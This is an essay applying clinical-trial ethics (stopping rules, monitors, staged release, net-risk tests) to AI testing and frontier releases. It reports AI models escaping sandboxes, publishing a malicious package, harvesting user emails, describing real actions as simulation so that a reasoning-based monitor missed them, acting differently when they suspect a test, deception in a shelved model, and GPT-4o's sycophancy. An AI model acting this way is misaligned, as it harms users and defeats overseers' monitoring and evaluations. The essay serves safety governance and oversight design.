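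A rule that ended the Mythos 5 run at the first outside connection would have stopped the model more than 1,300 actions before the harm. The model reached the real internet at about action 30, decided to publish the malicious package somewhere between actions 60 and 69, and spent most of the run trying to get an account. It published the package at around action 1,400. There was far less time to stop Opus 4.7, which found the real company at about action 1,816 and was downloading users' email addresses by action 1,841. A person who checked twice a day would have missed that, so the stop has to be automatic.

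A monitor's effectiveness also depends on what it reviews. Anthropic tested one that reviewed records after the event, including the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept describing everything as a simulation in its reasoning. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A clinical trial would have the same weakness if participants decided whether their own symptoms counted.

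Anthropic has since added live monitors that halt a test or training run if a model probes the boundaries of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. This is a real stopping rule because it depends on an event anyone can check and takes effect without anyone having to be persuaded. Giving models a working way to abandon a broken task would also help. When researchers replayed the unreleased model's run with that option, the model gave up every time within four steps of losing its target.

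Failures were rare. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs in the July review, or about one in 23,500. Because the developer was going to do all of the runs, a board should have considered their total risk, even if it might well have called the risk of any single run negligible.

### Why suspicion of a test weakens the result

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that nothing was real. In September it changed its mind. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the evidence from the run one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labeled about 1% of it as real in its reasoning. Anthropic concluded that the reasoning was biased toward continuing and that the models had been reckless.

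Newer models do better in later tests, though the tests measure different things:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful act in an imitation of the incidents | 82% | Opus 5: 31%; Mythos 5.1: 33% |
| Attempt to leave the sandbox when the task required it | 59% | Opus 5: 15%; Mythos 5.1: 0% |
| Use of outside files or passwords in a weakened sandbox | 39% | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

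A *sandbox* is a closed environment that a program isn't supposed to leave. The first two rows come from Anthropic's September assessment and the last from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Help Net Security also reports that Mythos 5.2's outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models.

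That suspicion makes the low figures hard to interpret. In Anthropic's imitation of the incidents, the model's reasoning treated something as fake in every run with a severely harmful act, and it was correct, because the imitation was fake. Suppose a model acts harmfully in 40% of the runs it treats as fake and in none of the runs it treats as real. If it treats 90% of the test runs as fake, the measured rate is 0.9 × 40% = 36%. If a more convincing test leads it to treat only 10% as fake, the measured rate falls to 4%, even though the model hasn't changed.

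The error can also run the other way. A model might behave better when it suspects a test, in which case a low rate in testing is weak evidence about ordinary use. Researchers could allow for the error if they knew its direction. Because they don't, a fall from 39% to 3% could mean that the model has improved, that it has become more or less likely to suspect a test, or both. Anthropic has evidence that part of the improvement is genuine, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were less harmful than Mythos 5 even in runs where they concluded that everything was fake.

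Researchers also can't simply discard the runs in which a model writes that it is being tested, because what a model writes about its situation is a poor guide to what it will do. At one point in the Mythos 5 replay, researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original route only when it was told bluntly that it had reached a live machine on the public internet.

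This is a problem of research ethics as well as measurement, because a study's risks aren't justified if it can't answer its question. The obvious remedy is more realistic tests, but the most realistic ones involve real systems and real people. Minimizing risk therefore conflicts with getting a valid answer more here than it did in the four incidents.

One partial way around this is to replay a saved run with simulated responses, which exposes nobody to harm. Anthropic did this to find out what would have made the models stop, though it puts more trust in reading the reasoning they wrote at the time. Another is to study records of work the model is already doing, which are even more realistic. Anthropic now monitors nearly all its internal use of AI agents after the fact. Searching those records for recklessness adds almost no risk, like taking a research sample from a spinal tap that the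 patient's doctor has already ordered, but it can reveal only the behavior that ordinary work happens to provoke.

### An outside monitor

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has come closest to the role of a trial's outside monitor. In the autumn of 2026, it examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the findings. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. It based these estimates on interviews and internal data, including test scores of unreleased models.

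Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other AI developers.

Secrecy alone doesn't disqualify a monitor. The people who monitor a drug trial also keep its interim results from the public, and METR saw the evidence and was free to share its main conclusions. Anthropic's reason for secrecy might even count as a way of reducing risk, if faster competitors would make the world more dangerous. But a company would also want to hide the same information for commercial reasons, and a reader can't tell which motive is behind the secrecy. Giving a regulator the right to see the full version would be better than asking everyone to trust the company.

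A larger difference from a drug trial is that nobody can say promptly whether Anthropic has crossed the thresholds its policy sets for how much AI is speeding up research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. A stopping rule can't prevent much if people are still debating months later whether it applied.

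The evidence behind such judgments has been weak before. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report from February didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR criticized the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. A board would have asked Anthropic to choose a better measure beforehand.

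### The proposed wait

A mistake could spread furthest in the last component of the protocol, using a model to build its successor, because an undetected flaw could influence the next model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law limiting how fast this can happen. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) describes the proposal as a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it for AI research inside the company. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

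Critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer almost indescribably inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, starting with a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

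In the forecasting model Gould and Bostock use, waiting 60 days before using a new model delays superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and waiting 14 days delays it by 37. The effect is modest because research continues with the previous, only slightly worse model. They conclude that the proposal wouldn't provide the extra year or two Amodei has hoped for. But such a short delay also makes the precaution very hard to refuse. If the older model can do nearly the same work for two months, the risk of using the new one immediately is unnecessary.

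The main argument against waiting is competition. Amodei points out that six weeks is a long time when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is a better excuse than a drug company's wish to save time, since the worry is that a less careful developer will get ahead and create more risk. The argument is weaker against a wait required by law than against a voluntary one, because a law would hold back all the American companies together.

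What staff do during the wait matters more than its exact length. In a first drug trial, the length depends on how long reactions take to appear, but the TGN1412 plan's 14-day wait between dose levels helped nobody because the danger did not come from raising the dose. Anthropic took about three months to discover the April break-in and longer to discover January's, so even a 90-day wait might have ended before anyone found anything. Once staff searched the records, they found three incidents within two days. The proposal would be stronger if it listed the checks that a model must pass before the wait can end.

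### When only a frontier model will do

Developers reply that some safety questions can be answered only on frontier models. This is plainly right for questions about a particular model. A company that wants to know whether its model can break into a bank has to test that model. As Anthropic says, safety testing happens before release because nobody yet knows what the model can do. In its assessment, Mythos 5 averaged about 4 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, averaged about 2.4, so using its score to predict that of Mythos 5 would have given the wrong answer.

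The reply is also used to justify building the model in the first place, but it is much weaker there, because how the model will behave is an urgent question only because somebody has decided to build it. A developer that wants to count the training run as a necessary risk of safety research needs a research question whose answer matters even if it never sells the model, such as whether a safeguard that other companies already rely on will stop working at the next level of ability.

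It would also need evidence that safer methods had failed. Experiments on older models can show more than one might expect. None of the production models Anthropic tested carried out a simplified imitation of the Hugging Face attack. But when researchers trained a version of the older Claude Opus 4.8 to cheat at its tasks, it did so in 38% of runs. This is decent evidence that rewarding cheating in training can lead to serious misbehavior, and researchers got it without a new frontier model.

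Even the jump in biased reasoning at Mythos 5 may not have required a large model to study. Researchers took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more of the tasks that teach a model to accept limits. The resulting model averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. So the training tasks explain part of the difference, and perhaps a smaller model trained with and without them would have shown the same effect. If a developer ran that experiment first, wrote down what it implied for the large model, and then found that the large model behaved differently, it would have evidence, rather than an assumption, that the small-model experiment could not settle the question. That is the kind of evidence a board should accept.

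## Minimizing risk in release and use

A release usually exposes far more people than testing does, and they use the model in ways its developer never tried. Drug companies have the same problem, since a drug that seemed safe in 50 volunteers may later go to millions of patients. They deal with it by giving the drug to more people in each phase, and each phase must produce certain evidence before the next can start.

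### How drug trials enlarge exposure

The regulations of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describe three phases before approval:

| Phase | Usual number of people | What it should show before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80, often healthy volunteers | How the body handles the drug and which doses people tolerate |
| 2 | Up to a few hundred patients | Some evidence that the drug works, and its common short-term side effects |
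| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and what doctors need to know to prescribe it |

Companies keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. The FDA has traditionally wanted two successful late-stage trials, but Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* describes a newer one-trial standard, under which a single study may have to provide most of the evidence.

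The size of each phase matters because small groups reliably reveal only common harms. If a harm affects each person with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once among *n* people is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A harm that affects 1 person in 10 will almost certainly appear among 50 volunteers. One that affects 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of appearing in that group, and it takes about 3,000 people to raise the chance to 95%. The early phases can therefore detect common harms while few people are exposed, but rarer harms are usually detected only in phase 3 or later.

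A trial also has a protocol with a stated question, a monitor and often a stopping rule. Participants can leave whenever they like, and the company can stop supplying the drug.

### What gradual release has in common with a trial

AI developers also release in steps. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest, and watched for misuse between releases. A developer today might release a model first to its own staff, then to outside testers, then to some customers, and then to everyone. This roughly meets van de Poel's condition on scaling up.

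In some ways a developer is better placed than a drug company to reduce risk after release. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can monitor use in real time, while a doctor may not hear about a side effect until the patient's next visit. The developer can also tighten a filter overnight, whereas no one can change a drug after a patient has taken it.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so much that it would endorse obviously bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after finishing the rollout. The company later wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had first tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the good results.

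The small trial didn't help, because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like flattery. Testing ten times as many users would only have made the misleading result more precise. OpenAI also had no rule for how much unease among its testers should delay a release, so it had to decide after seeing the good numbers. It has since said that behavior problems can block a launch.

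OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly, but withdrawing a model is harder once people depend on it. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that it soon brought the old model back for paying customers. If a dangerous model were equally popular, its developer would face the same pressure to keep it running.

### The Utah acne pilot

A small experiment in Utah is much more like a drug trial than most AI releases are. In October 2026, Nolla Health began letting an AI system issue new prescriptions for acne. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the system can choose only from a fixed set of creams and gels. It must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne, among others.

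ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's plan:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
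3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician at the first stage and a weekly sample at the third, but the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two physicians and a monthly sample, as the company does.

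The system can move on only if it agrees with the physicians at least 95% of the time, there are no serious adverse events, and the state approves in writing. The state also requires that the system never miss a "hard stop," meaning a patient it should have turned away.

Suppose the system causes a serious harm to 1 patient in 1,000, and that the first two stages cover 500 patients in total.

| | Patients so far | Expected number harmed | Chance that nobody is harmed |
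|---|---|---|---|
| End of stage 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 90% |
| End of stage 2 | 500 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Later, if the app does well | 10,000 | 10 | Almost none |

The first two stages limit the damage well, since this flaw would probably harm one person at most, but they are poor at detecting it. A system with this flaw would get through both stages without hurting anyone 61% of the time, and the state would see a perfect safety record. If the flaw harmed 1 patient in 50 instead, the system would have only a 13% chance of getting through even the first stage without hurting anyone. The rule about adverse events therefore detects common harms well but often misses rare ones.

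The 95% rule doesn't fill the gap. A system that made one terrible mistake in every 1,000 cases and was otherwise perfect would agree with the physicians 99.9% of the time. Nolla also says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations before the pilot, so it started above the 95% threshold.

Reviewing a prescription before it goes out can prevent a mistake if the mistake is visible in the file. Reviewing it afterwards is too late to protect the patient who got the wrong cream a few days earlier, but it can stop the system from repeating the error. Neither review helps much if the file is misleading. If a photograph makes some other skin disease look like acne, the system and both physicians may make the same wrong diagnosis, which will be counted as agreement.

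Sampling is an even weaker safeguard. If ten of 10,000 patients are harmed, a 10% sample will include one of them on average and has about a 35% chance of including none. A physician reviews every reported side effect, so these misses matter most when patients don't know that anything is wrong, such as when someone keeps treating the wrong disease.

Some harms would not show up at any stage. The creams include clindamycin, an antibiotic, and heavy use of antibiotics can breed resistant bacteria. If easy access to the app greatly increased clindamycin use, part of the harm would fall on people who had never heard of the app, and reviews of individual prescriptions would not detect it.

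Still, the pilot's design is reasonable for mild acne. A severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours and triggers a stopping rule that returns the system to full review by physicians. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which the company signed, lasts 12 months, requires a plan to "monitor and minimize both identified and potential risks," and forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm. Patients give informed consent and can reach a human physician at any time, and the state can end the pilot at will. Most of the creams' side effects should also fade once a patient stops treatment.

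An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written, shows that a gate can measure the wrong thing. The AI could originally move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. Utah allows up to about 200 medicines, so a full list would average little more than one checked prescription per medicine, and the common ones might account for nearly all 250. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board wrote to the state in April 2026 with concerns about the pilot. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group can advance. Even then, a problem that affects 1 prescription in 1,000 has only a 22% chance of appearing in a given group's 250 prescriptions.

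A drug that enters phase 3 is normally the same drug that passed phase 2, but a company can update an AI system at any time. If it replaces the model after the 500th patient, the evidence from those patients is about a different product. A careful protocol would specify which changes send the system back to stage 1.

Utah's permission also covers only state law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether the app is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether the FDA had to review it before the pilot began. The state replies in general terms that its pilots don't interfere with the FDA's authority, which doesn't answer her question.

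### One model, two kinds of access

Frontier developers also limit risk by giving different people different versions of a model. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

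This fits the duty to minimize risk fairly well. Someone who wants help with a spreadsheet gains nothing from a model that will also write an attack on a power station, so for that user the risk is unnecessary. A company that looks for security holes to fix them may need this ability. A review board would probably accept the split and then ask whether each applicant's work needs Mythos or could be done with Fable.

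It would also ask how well the safeguards hold. Suppose that Fable has 100 million users, that 1 in 100,000 of them tries to do something seriously harmful, and that the safeguards stop 99% of these attempts. Then ten of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The failures may not be independent. The dangerous abilities are still in the model, so if somebody publishes a trick that gets around the safeguards, it may work for everybody until the company blocks it.

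Separating users is also different from staging. Trials admit more people in each phase as the evidence improves, while the Fable and Mythos split gives different users different abilities regardless of the evidence. A developer could do both, for instance by admitting a few dozen organizations to Mythos and checking what they did with it before admitting hundreds. Safeguards against misuse also don't address every risk, since in the break-ins during testing, the models did harm that no user had asked for.

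### A model that stayed on the shelf

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

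The company had a product ready and a release date in mind, but it stopped because of a test result, as a phased system is supposed to ensure. This is also evidence that developers' safety tests can change what they do. OpenAI lost little by stopping, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

But OpenAI made the decision alone. In a large drug trial, the protocol usually sets the threshold for stopping, and an independent committee tells the company when the results have reached it. Jain's statement implies that OpenAI had standards, but outsiders can't tell how exact they were or whether a slightly better score, or more pressure from a competitor, would have changed the decision. Shelving a release also leaves the risks of internal deployment in place if staff keep using the model.

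Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a model which isn't safe enough will pass by luck. If such a model has a 20% chance of passing each time, and its developer tests it three times with small changes that don't help, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this with GPT-6.2 Astra. But the more often developers shelve models and try again, the more they need tests that nobody has used while fixing the last version.

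### The European rules on real-world tests

The European Union's AI Act turns many of the features of a trial into law, for some kinds of AI. It treats certain uses as "high-risk," including systems that choose between job applicants or grade students. A company that wants to test such a system in real-world conditions before selling it must meet a list of conditions. The main ones are:

- The company writes a plan that covers the test's objectives, methods, population and monitoring, and an authority approves it. In most countries, 30 days without an answer count as approval.
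- It registers the test in an EU database.
- The people in the test give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and can have their data deleted. There is a narrow exception for law enforcement.
- The test lasts no longer than it needs to, with a limit of six months that the company can extend once by another six.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and they can reverse or disregard whatever the system decides.
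- After a serious incident, the company must report it and fix the problem at once, or else suspend or end the test.

The Act also exempts systems that people develop and use solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development done before a product reaches the market. The second exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. This limit is sensible because it depends on whether outsiders are exposed rather than on what the company calls its work.

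The main requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The Act's conditions for real-world tests are in a different chapter, which kept the 2026 date. So for now a company may need consent and an approved plan to try out a hiring system on 500 applicants, while most of the requirements for selling the same system to every employer in Europe don't yet apply. This is the imbalance that Meyer complained about.

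These conditions mostly don't apply to frontier releases. A general chatbot isn't high-risk under the Act just because it is powerful, and offering it to the public counts as putting it on the market, which doesn't require anyone's consent. The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce risks to society at large and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to release the models in stages.

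### Where staging stops working

Staged release relies on the developer being able to return to an earlier stage. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't do this because it can't recall the copies. Other people can also train away the safeguards, usually for a small fraction of the cost of the original training.

A developer could still offer the model on its own computers for six months and publish the weights afterwards. This would reveal mistakes that ordinary users run into, but it would reveal less about what people can do after removing the safeguards. That is the main extra risk of publishing, so the developer would have to remove the safeguards itself and test for it separately. Open weights let outside researchers study the model closely, and users don't have to depend on one company. If equally capable weights are already public, one more set may also add little risk.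 But for the first model with some dangerous ability, publication is a single irreversible step, and the evidence for it should be much stronger than for a release the developer can undo.

Utah officials apply a similar rule to medical pilots. They are less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would cause harm that is severe or hard to undo, and they want more evidence as the risk grows.

Rare catastrophes are a problem even when a developer can withdraw its model. Suppose 1 user in 10 million would use the model to cause a disaster. A first stage with 100,000 users would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, and probably less in practice, because the developer knows something about early testers. A full release to a billion users would include about 100. The first stage would almost certainly go well, and the developer would learn almost nothing about this danger from its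 success.

Some harms can't appear at small scale. Releasing a model to a thousand users won't cause mass unemployment, however good the model is. Other harms arise only when millions of copies of a model interact, or when a whole industry relies on one model and it fails everywhere on the same day.

Waiting between doses would have helped in the TGN1412 trial because the first reaction would have hurt one man, and the researchers could have stopped before dosing the others. If the first bad event kills thousands of people, even the fastest monitoring can only help prevent the next one. For dangers like this, developers need evidence before release, from tests of what the model can do and how well its safeguards resist determined attack. Gradual release is a useful check on those tests, but it can't replace them.

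### The cost of waiting

Holding a product back also hurts people, though they are harder to see. About one in three Americans live somewhere with too little health care, according to ASCO AI in Oncology, and Nolla's app costs $4.99 a month. If 10,000 people in Utah would have used the app right away, at least 9,500 of them have to wait 12 weeks or more because of the first two stages. For mild acne this is a small loss, and most of them could see a doctor in the meantime.

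The harm from delay isn't always small. If a tool would save 1,000 lives a year, a precaution that delays it by 60 days would lead to about 164 deaths that the tool could have prevented. Avoiding a delay that leaves sick people without treatment is a much better reason to accept some risk than saving the few days at stake in the TGN1412 trial. The Belmont principle of beneficence includes a duty to maximize benefits, so a board can't assume that the slowest schedule is the most ethical.

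Drug regulators have ways to reduce this downside. The FDA can let seriously ill patients who have no good alternative take an unapproved drug outside a trial. Giving security companies early access to Mythos is similar, because they have an urgent use for it.

Stopping rules can also end a trial early because a treatment is working, not only because it is causing harm. In 1986 researchers were comparing AZT, the first effective drug against AIDS, with a placebo. After 19 of the 137 patients on placebo had died, compared with 1 of the 145 on AZT, the monitoring board recommended ending the trial early, and the patients on placebo were offered the drug. A developer could write a similar rule into a release plan, specifying which results would speed up the release and which would stop it. People waiting for the model's benefits would then have some assurance that the delay will end when the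 evidence is good enough.

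## The net-risk test applied to a frontier model

Suppose a developer has trained a new frontier model and must choose between releasing it now and testing it for another six months. The developer has already added every safeguard that wouldn't delay the release, so a review board using the net-risk test can go straight to comparing the remaining risks with the benefits. This choice is realistic. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) write that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely.

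### One decision, two release dates

The figures in this example are invented. They stand for best guesses, made beforehand, of how many people in every 1,000 the model would kill and how many it would save through medical progress.

| Option | Risk added | Risk removed | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Release after six months of testing | 0.5 | 1.9 | +1.4 |

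The added risk could be an average over very different possibilities. For example, the model might have a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of having a flaw that would kill 10 in every 1,000 people, which averages out to 1 in 1,000. If six months of testing had a 50% chance of finding and fixing the flaw, the average would fall to 0.5 in 1,000.

Compared with never releasing the model, releasing it now carries no absolute net risk, because it lowers the average person's chance of death by 1 in 1,000. In a world of 8 billion people, that saves 8 million lives. Waiting would lower the chance of death by 1.4 in 1,000, so releasing now carries a relative net risk of 1.4 − 1 = 0.4 in 1,000. That amounts to 3.2 million more expected deaths than if the release waited.

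The 3.2 million expected deaths are an average across possible outcomes. If the danger is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model kills everybody, then 999 times out of 1,000 nobody dies of it, the cures arrive, and the release looks like a success. The calculation gives a small chance of losing everyone the same weight as a certain loss of the same average size. Many people would consider the small chance worse, since nobody would be left to recover. A board that agreed would have a further reason to wait.

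The last step of the test is to add up the net risks. If several companies made a total of ten releases over a couple of years, each with a relative net risk of 0.4 in 1,000, the total would be about 4 in 1,000, or 32 million expected deaths, even though each release might seem tolerable on its own.

### Which figures matter

The relative net risk is the risk that testing would remove minus the benefit lost to the delay, or 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The total benefit isn't part of this calculation. A company that expects its model to cure cancer has a good reason to release it eventually, but to justify releasing it now, the company has to show how much of that benefit would be lost by waiting six months.

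Changing one assumption at a time gives these results, again per 1,000 people:

| Assumption | Balance now | Balance after waiting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | +1 | +1.4 | Wait |
| Testing cuts the added risk only to 0.95 | +1 | +0.95 | Release now |
| The delay loses 0.6 of the benefit | +1 | +0.9 | Release now |
| The added risk is 0.1, and testing halves it | +1.9 | +1.85 | Release now |
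| The added risk is 10, and testing halves it | −8 | −3.1 | Neither |

In the last row, waiting is better than releasing now, but both are worse than not releasing the model at all. More generally, if testing halves the risk and the delay loses 5% of the benefit, waiting beats releasing now whenever the added risk is more than a tenth of the benefit.

The second row matters because extra testing doesn't always achieve much. If models can tell they are being tested, or the developer has already run every test it knows how to run, six more months of testing might remove very little risk. A board should therefore ask what the testing will look for and what the developer would do if it found something.

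The 5% loss from a six-month delay assumes that the benefits arrive evenly over ten years. If a newer model would replace this one after two years, the delay would eliminate a quarter of the benefit, or 0.5, and the two options would tie.

The delay could also do far more harm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Roughly 60 million people die each year, so if cures could prevent half of those deaths, a six-month delay in getting them would mean 15 million more deaths. That is about 1.9 per 1,000 people worldwide, which would easily make releasing now the better choice. This is the best argument against waiting, but it assumes that holding back one model for six months would delay every cure by six months. Researchers would still have the previous model, and the developer could give medical laboratories the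 new one early. Clinical testing of new treatments can also take 10 to 15 years, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so if testing is the bottleneck, getting ideas sooner would save fewer lives.

Delaying release for more testing can eventually worsen the balance. Suppose a second six months of testing would reduce the added risk only from 0.5 to 0.45 and reduce the benefit by another 0.1. The balance would fall from 1.4 to 1.35, so the developer should release the model after the first six months.

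### What experts estimate

Surveys of experts mostly ask about AI as a whole and not about single releases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports one from May and June 2026. It asked for the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert gave these answers:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
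|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

"Slow" progress meant that by 2030 AI is still only a capable assistant, and "rapid" progress meant that it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Such a catastrophe kills at least one person in ten, so a 1% chance of it gives the average person at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, which happens to match the invented figure for releasing now. With slow progress, the equivalent figure for 2030 is 0.08 in 1,000.

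These estimates cover all AI systems together, and one release can account for only part of the danger and part of the benefits. If every figure in the example were ten times smaller, waiting would still be better, but releasing now would lead to 320,000 additional expected deaths instead of 3.2 million.

Other estimates are much higher. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports these figures and put an adapted version of the question to the audience of an event at Harvard. The audience's mean was 50.5% before the event, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend.

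Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the 2023 survey framed its question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the survey asked about such outcomes in four ways and got a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This is a decent answer to the complaint about wording, but it doesn't show that AI researchers are good at predicting catastrophes.

Individual experts differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, 10–25% from Dario Amodei and 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy, but warns that many experts don't give a time frame and that they define "doom" differently. Definitions matter in surveys too. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five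 years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, losses of more than $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, so an event could qualify without killing anyone, and the result isn't directly comparable with the Forecasting Research Institute's less alarming figures.

The range of estimates is wide enough to support every verdict in the table of assumptions. With an added risk of 0.08 in 1,000 and the original benefits, the developer should release now. If the model had a 5% chance of killing everyone, the added risk would be 50 in 1,000, and even half that would be far too high for the release to be acceptable. A board couldn't settle this by averaging the experts' answers. It could give some weight to waiting, because after the six months the developer can still release, or decide not to if it has learned something alarming.

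### If a rival will release anyway

So far the comparator has been a world in which nobody releases such a model for six months. (A more specialized system would be another possible comparator.) One developer may not be able to bring that world about. Its argument for releasing now would go like this:

1. If this developer waits, a rival will release a similar model now anyway.
2. The rival's model will be at least as dangerous.
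3. So people will face about the same risk even if this developer waits.
4. An alternative counts as a comparator only if the developer can bring it about.
5. So the board should compare releasing now with a world in which the rival has released, and against that comparator there is no relative net risk.

Suppose the balance for the public is +1 if any developer releases now and +1.4 only if all of them wait. If one developer waits while others release, the balance is still +1. That developer's own decision to release therefore carries no relative net risk, although the developers together could avoid a relative net risk of 0.4 by all waiting.

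But this doesn't give the developer a reason to release. With these figures, waiting while the rival releases does the public no harm, and waiting does some good if the rival waits too. A developer that cared only about the public would therefore wait. Waiting does put the developer's own position at risk. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down, but a company or country that slows down alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. A company's lost sales aren't a risk to the people the model endangers, so they don't belong in the net-risk test. A country's defeat might be such a risk if the winner would use AI to oppress people.

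To justify releasing a model, the developer has to claim that it would draw people away from a worse one. Amodei has made a similar claim about Anthropic as a whole, that the company could make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist by building AI carefully and getting competitors to follow. Amodei also concedes that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The net-risk calculation has to include that acceleration.

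If a developer excuses its model's risks because a rival would impose them anyway, it can't take full credit for benefits that the rival would also have provided. A similar model from the rival would produce most of the same cures. Suppose the rival's model adds a risk of 1 and removes 2, and a second model would add another 0.5 but remove only another 0.1. The second release would then have an *absolute* net risk of 0.4.

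The first premise has a further problem, because each developer's claim helps to make the others' claims true. Suppose two companies would each wait if the other did, but each releases now because it expects the other to. Neither would have released regardless of what the other did. A board that reviewed them one at a time could approve both, and everyone would bear a net risk of 0.4 that the companies could have avoided together. AI developers help create the race they cite as an excuse, whereas a drug company that lowers a trial's net risk by moving it to a poorer country usually didn't cause the bad care there.

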